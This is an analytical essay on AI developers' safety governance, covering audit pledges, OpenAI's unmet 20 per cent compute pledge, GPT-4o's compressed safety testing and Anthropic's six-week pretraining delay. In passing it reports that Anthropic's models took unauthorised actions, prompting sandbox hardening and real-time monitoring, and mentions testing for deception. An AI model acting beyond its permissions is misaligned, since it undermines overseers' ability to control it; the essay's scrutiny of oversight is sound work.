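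The experts' complaints about the top three companies concerned who makes decisions. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, although the engineers there mostly kept the rules and changed what they accepted under them, while the AI companies have rewritten their rules.

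A letter grade is convenient for a legislator or a journalist but is a poor guide to any single decision, because it combines watermarks, military contracts, benchmark results and plans for preventing extinction. The panel is also not neutral on all of these subjects. David Krueger, one of its seven members, co-wrote the interview study by Field and colleagues and founded an organisation concerned with AI risk. That doesn't make his judgments wrong, but panel members had discretion under the index in how they weighed the evidence, and seven other experts might have weighed it differently.

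### The audits on their way

More outsiders will soon have some kind of access. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House pledge that included independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a continuation of self-regulation. It set no dates. In December the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to some:

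- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. Optimistically, they might get a say in the standards. Each company will choose its own auditor, which is normal in accounting but has caused some famous failures there.

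Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law in the US to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company cannot drop a legal duty when its priorities change, as it could a pledge, and annual audits would let a reader compare one year with the next. But the audits do not start until 2028, and several generations of models will have come out by then.

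The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside the companies. This is the version that would resemble bank supervision, since the companies could not choose the evaluators or end their contracts. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. But government evaluators might be legally barred from publishing what they learn, and regulatory staff who hope for jobs at the companies have the same conflict of interest as doctoral students who do.

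### An auditor's question and an ethnographer's

An auditor asks whether a company did what a standard requires, or whether the evidence supports the company's claims. An ethnographer asks how people at the company came to see the standard, the evidence and the risk as they do. Suppose a safety team presents its test results four days after receiving a model, and nobody at the meeting finds that strange. The auditor would check whether the company's framework required those tests and whether the team completed them, while the ethnographer would ask why four days seemed normal to everyone there.

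A board or a legislature can act on the answer to the auditor's question, and can get that answer while the model is still in use. Vaughan's book, by contrast, came out ten years after the Challenger launch. An audit also names the company, and another auditor can repeat it.

But an audit can be only as demanding as its standard. Suppose an auditor had visited NASA in late 1985 to check whether managers had properly documented the O-ring problem and used the waiver procedure correctly. On Vaughan's account, the auditor would have found the paperwork largely in order. The audit would have missed the underlying trouble because its checklist did not cover what the engineers had gradually learned to accept. An audit of a developer's compliance with its safety framework could miss the same kind of problem.

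METR's reviewers are somewhere between the two. When they judged that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, they were criticising the standard of proof as well as the company's compliance with it. They are also now well placed to notice ethnographic facts, such as which objections staff raise informally and later drop. But their job is to assess risk, and a risk report has no obvious place for such observations.

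An embedded evaluator could keep dated notes on who proposed a test, who objected and what changed before approval. The notes would take little time to write, and the company and the evaluator could agree to seal them for some years. They would cover ordinary releases as well as disastrous ones, which an inquiry's archive seldom does. Anthropic and the people in the notes would have to consent, and some of those people might then talk less freely.

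## Three decisions compared across the sources

Nobody has published notes of that kind for any of the three decisions compared here. The decisions are OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research, its testing of the GPT-4o model in 2024, and Anthropic's delay in training its next model in late 2026. A researcher has to piece each one together from announcements, leaks, resignation posts and a little testimony.

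### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and longtime OpenAI researcher Jan Leike led it. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

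The promise was unusually concrete for this industry, but it was still hard to interpret. The South China Morning Post took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The words "to date" suggest a smaller amount, a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by then (an invented figure), the pledge would cover 20,000. Those would be 2 per cent of the total if OpenAI had a million chips four years later.

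OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Sutskever left in the middle of May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. On 17 May Leike posted on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The claim about compute makes his post more useful than most resignation statements, because whether the team got its chips is a question of fact.

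Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that six people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

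One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have had until July 2027 to deliver, but it closed the team in 2024.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. With Sutskever sidelined, the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. If the five are right, the refusals may have been connected to the boardroom fight. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings, in which case safety research was probably losing an ordinary contest for scarce chips from the start. Comparing how often executives refused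 other teams' flex requests in the same months could test this, but those figures have never been made public.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and promising "rigorous testing" and "a very tight feedback loop". They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Their reply doesn't address the missing chips, though the research strategy it describes is defensible.

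The senators who questioned OpenAI that summer asked whether it would honour the pledge. On 1 August Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This looks like a retreat from a promise to one team, though it has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI had written that "we expect many teams to contribute". But a company-wide pledge is much easier to keep, because the company decides which work counts as safety.

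The Musk trial in 2026 might have cleared this up, since Sutskever and Murati both testified under oath. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". This confirms how its leader saw the team, but not what the team received. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that the judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers, and a 2023 dispute over chips would have been somewhat removed from the main subject. The testimony reported in the press does not appear to include how much compute the team got.

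There is strong evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the compute. Six sources support this, a named leader complained of shortages, and OpenAI never published figures to the contrary. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge was loosely worded. Quarterly figures for the compute the team requested, the compute it received and the company's total would settle most of the question.

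### Who counts as safety staff

More recent figures are no easier to interpret. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no number. Anthropic regards information about its compute as commercially sensitive, so outsiders tend to count people instead. In March, Olson estimated that the industry's safety staff would fit on one transatlantic flight, and thought investment in their jobs looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

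Anthropic has since announced large staff transfers. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. They come from the teams that do pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) and inference (running the finished model). Earlier in the year, around 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

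Adding these numbers together would overstate the number of safety staff. Reliability engineers mostly keep the service running. Privacy engineers protect customers, which has little to do with preventing a model from escaping human control. Security staff protect dangerous models from theft, but those models are also the company's most valuable property. Even alignment is ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, says the term covers both how well a model adheres to human values and how well it follows a user's instructions, and customers pay for the second anyway.

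The length of a transfer matters too. The 100 or so are following colleagues whom Anthropic moved indefinitely, but the engineers in the earlier group had "security exit criteria" to meet, which suggests that at least some expected to go back. A headcount might have included them all in September but not in December.

Dollar figures are rarer. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. That is a lot for a field in which one nonprofit with a handful of staff on site counts as a major reviewer, but not for a company whose stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay,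 2026). The investment is also an expectation rather than a contractual commitment, and it covers one kind of safety work.

Anyone comparing companies would need to choose the categories first and then count the same ones at each company. I would be wary of any single percentage. For example, someone could argue that the roughly 20 per cent overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring alone meets much of Altman's company-wide version of the pledge.

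### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its yearly developer conference. OpenAI began releasing the text and image features immediately but held back the new voice features for further safety work. Leike made his remark about shiny products four days after the announcement, but he did not name a product, so he may not have meant GPT-4o.

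In July the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. The newspaper had three anonymous sources. One said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI's spokeswoman answered that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that the evaluations had taken a single week and that this was enough time to complete them. But the team member conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and that the company was rethinking how it did the evaluations. This is probably the best testimony in the case, because someone defending the tests confirmed the critics'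 main factual claim. The disagreement was now about whether a week was enough.

The launch party is weaker evidence than it seems. A dated invitation would show that managers expected to launch, but companies plan events they may have to cancel. It would be more useful to know whether anyone had decided beforehand which result would cancel the party.

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked with versions of the model from early March to late June, so some of their testing took place after the public had the text model. OpenAI also reported running its own evaluations for catastrophic risks throughout development, with a "final sweep" before launch. The card suggests months of testing, while the Washington Post's account suggests one week. Both can be accurate, because the outside testers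 were looking for many kinds of harmful behaviour, and the week was for OpenAI's formal evaluations of catastrophic risk.

The card also records that the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model borderline "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" in the other categories. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a Medium model. In September the Wall Street Journal added a more serious allegation. Its sources said that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, that the first results were based on incomplete data, and that a post-launch analysis found the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

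The sources' account is hard to reconcile with the card. Perhaps they meant the line between Low and Medium, which the model had just crossed, according to the card. In that case the late finding would not have blocked the release, although managers would have approved it based on the wrong rating. Or they meant a stricter standard that isn't in the card. A dated copy of what the advisory group saw before 13 May would show which they meant. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, so a current test might not reveal the same problem.

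The sources also do not show who chose the date. "OpenAI's leaders" could mean Altman alone or several executives, and we do not know whether anyone working on safety asked for a postponement or only complained.

### Testing periods since then

Insiders described something similar as normal practice in April 2025, when they disclosed that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That could well be true of tests that a computer can run and score, but it is less convincing for dangers that take months to find, unless the automated tests look for them.

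By 2026 the number of days before release had become a less useful measure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, noted in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Outside testers could therefore have six weeks with the finished model and still miss the most dangerous period. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the breach support it.

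Companies have begun to describe restrictions at earlier stages. Rojas reports that Anthropic limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and that it paused general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). None of these statements includes a number of days, so it is difficult to tell whether testing has become longer since GPT-4o or has only moved earlier.

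### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

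This is a delay at a much earlier stage than the model's release, although several headlines described it as a pause in the release. The pause on general releases until the classifiers improve is a separate measure.

Anthropic had already paused some training environments that autumn after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios reported that Anthropic used the pause to add real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. At the time, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc slowdowns. By that standard, the November delay is more predictable than the earlier pause, because Anthropic gave its length and month in advance, but it is not much easier to verify.

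Mills's article of 24 November gives some outside support for the timing. In it, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to pretraining for the sake of security, so the decision predates the essay by at least six days. It is unknown whether the decision also came before the company's stock market debut on 19 November, when it might have mattered to investors.

Checking that the delay is real is much harder. Anthropic does not appear to have published a start date for the training run before postponing it, so outsiders cannot compare the plan with what happened. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining, in which case it would need its chips for the later stages of training anyway and the "delay" would be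 part of its normal cycle. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

I find that reply only partly reassuring, since employees who know the training schedule have a lot to lose by discussing it. But Anthropic is now a listed company, and an executive who misleads investors about something this important risks a lawsuit. METR's embedded team could presumably find out when the run had been due to start, and might be able to report that the delay was genuine without revealing details of the training. Until METR or somebody else confirms it, we have only Amodei's word for the six-week delay.

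The staff transfers are easier to check than the schedule, because more than 100 people know whether they have changed jobs, and so do their colleagues.

Insiders have said a lot about the general argument but not about this decision. Mills had more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, some thought the companies should stop training new ones, and staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety. So at least some people at these companies would have wanted a longer delay. Others presumably wanted no delay, perhaps including the managers who were about to lose their engineers, but the press has not reported any such objection.

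Amodei's claim that no incident lay behind the delay also needs careful reading. Nolan mentioned rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's claim can still be literally true, because a discovery is not a safety or security incident. But a model that can find such weaknesses is a very good reason to guard the next one better, so it would be worth asking when Anthropic's leaders learned of the result.

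Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He conceded in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the effect much lower. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

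Two to three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The effect is probably this small because research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November would have. In the same model, another measure in the essay has a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the period when AI is rapidly automating AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

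These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Amodei and Lifland also do not quite contradict each other, because Amodei was writing about Anthropic's own schedule and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate also leaves out the purpose Amodei gave. The extra weeks will have been worthwhile if they stop someone from stealing the weights, even if the capabilities arrive on the same day.

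It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. According to Nolan, its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice. The bigger sacrifice may involve the engineers. It is also unclear who made the decision. Amodei wrote that "we" had recently decided to require a higher standard, but his paragraph on the delay does not define that standard or name anyone who could declare it met.

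### Which source established what

The table gives the best evidence on four questions about each decision. None of it comes from fieldwork, academic interview studies or the Musk trial, although two people who knew about the computing pledge testified under oath at the trial.

| | OpenAI's computing pledge | GPT-4o's tests and release | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Reporter's sources: McGrew, Murati and others refused extra chips, according to Kahn | Reporters' sources: unnamed leaders set the date. System card: the advisory group recommended the risk rating | Not established. Company statement: "we" |
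| On what information | Not established | System card: the test results. Reporters' sources: the first results were incomplete | Company statement: security and alignment fell short of a new, undefined standard |
| Against which objections | Resignation posts: Leike's complaint about compute | Reporters' sources: safety staff thought the schedule too tight | Not established. Reporter's sources in Mills describe only the wider debate |
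| At what cost | Reporter's sources: the team could not pursue its more ambitious ideas. Amount of compute unknown | Reporters' sources: no time to double-check results | Company statement: six weeks and over 100 staff moved. Outside model by Lifland: two to three days |
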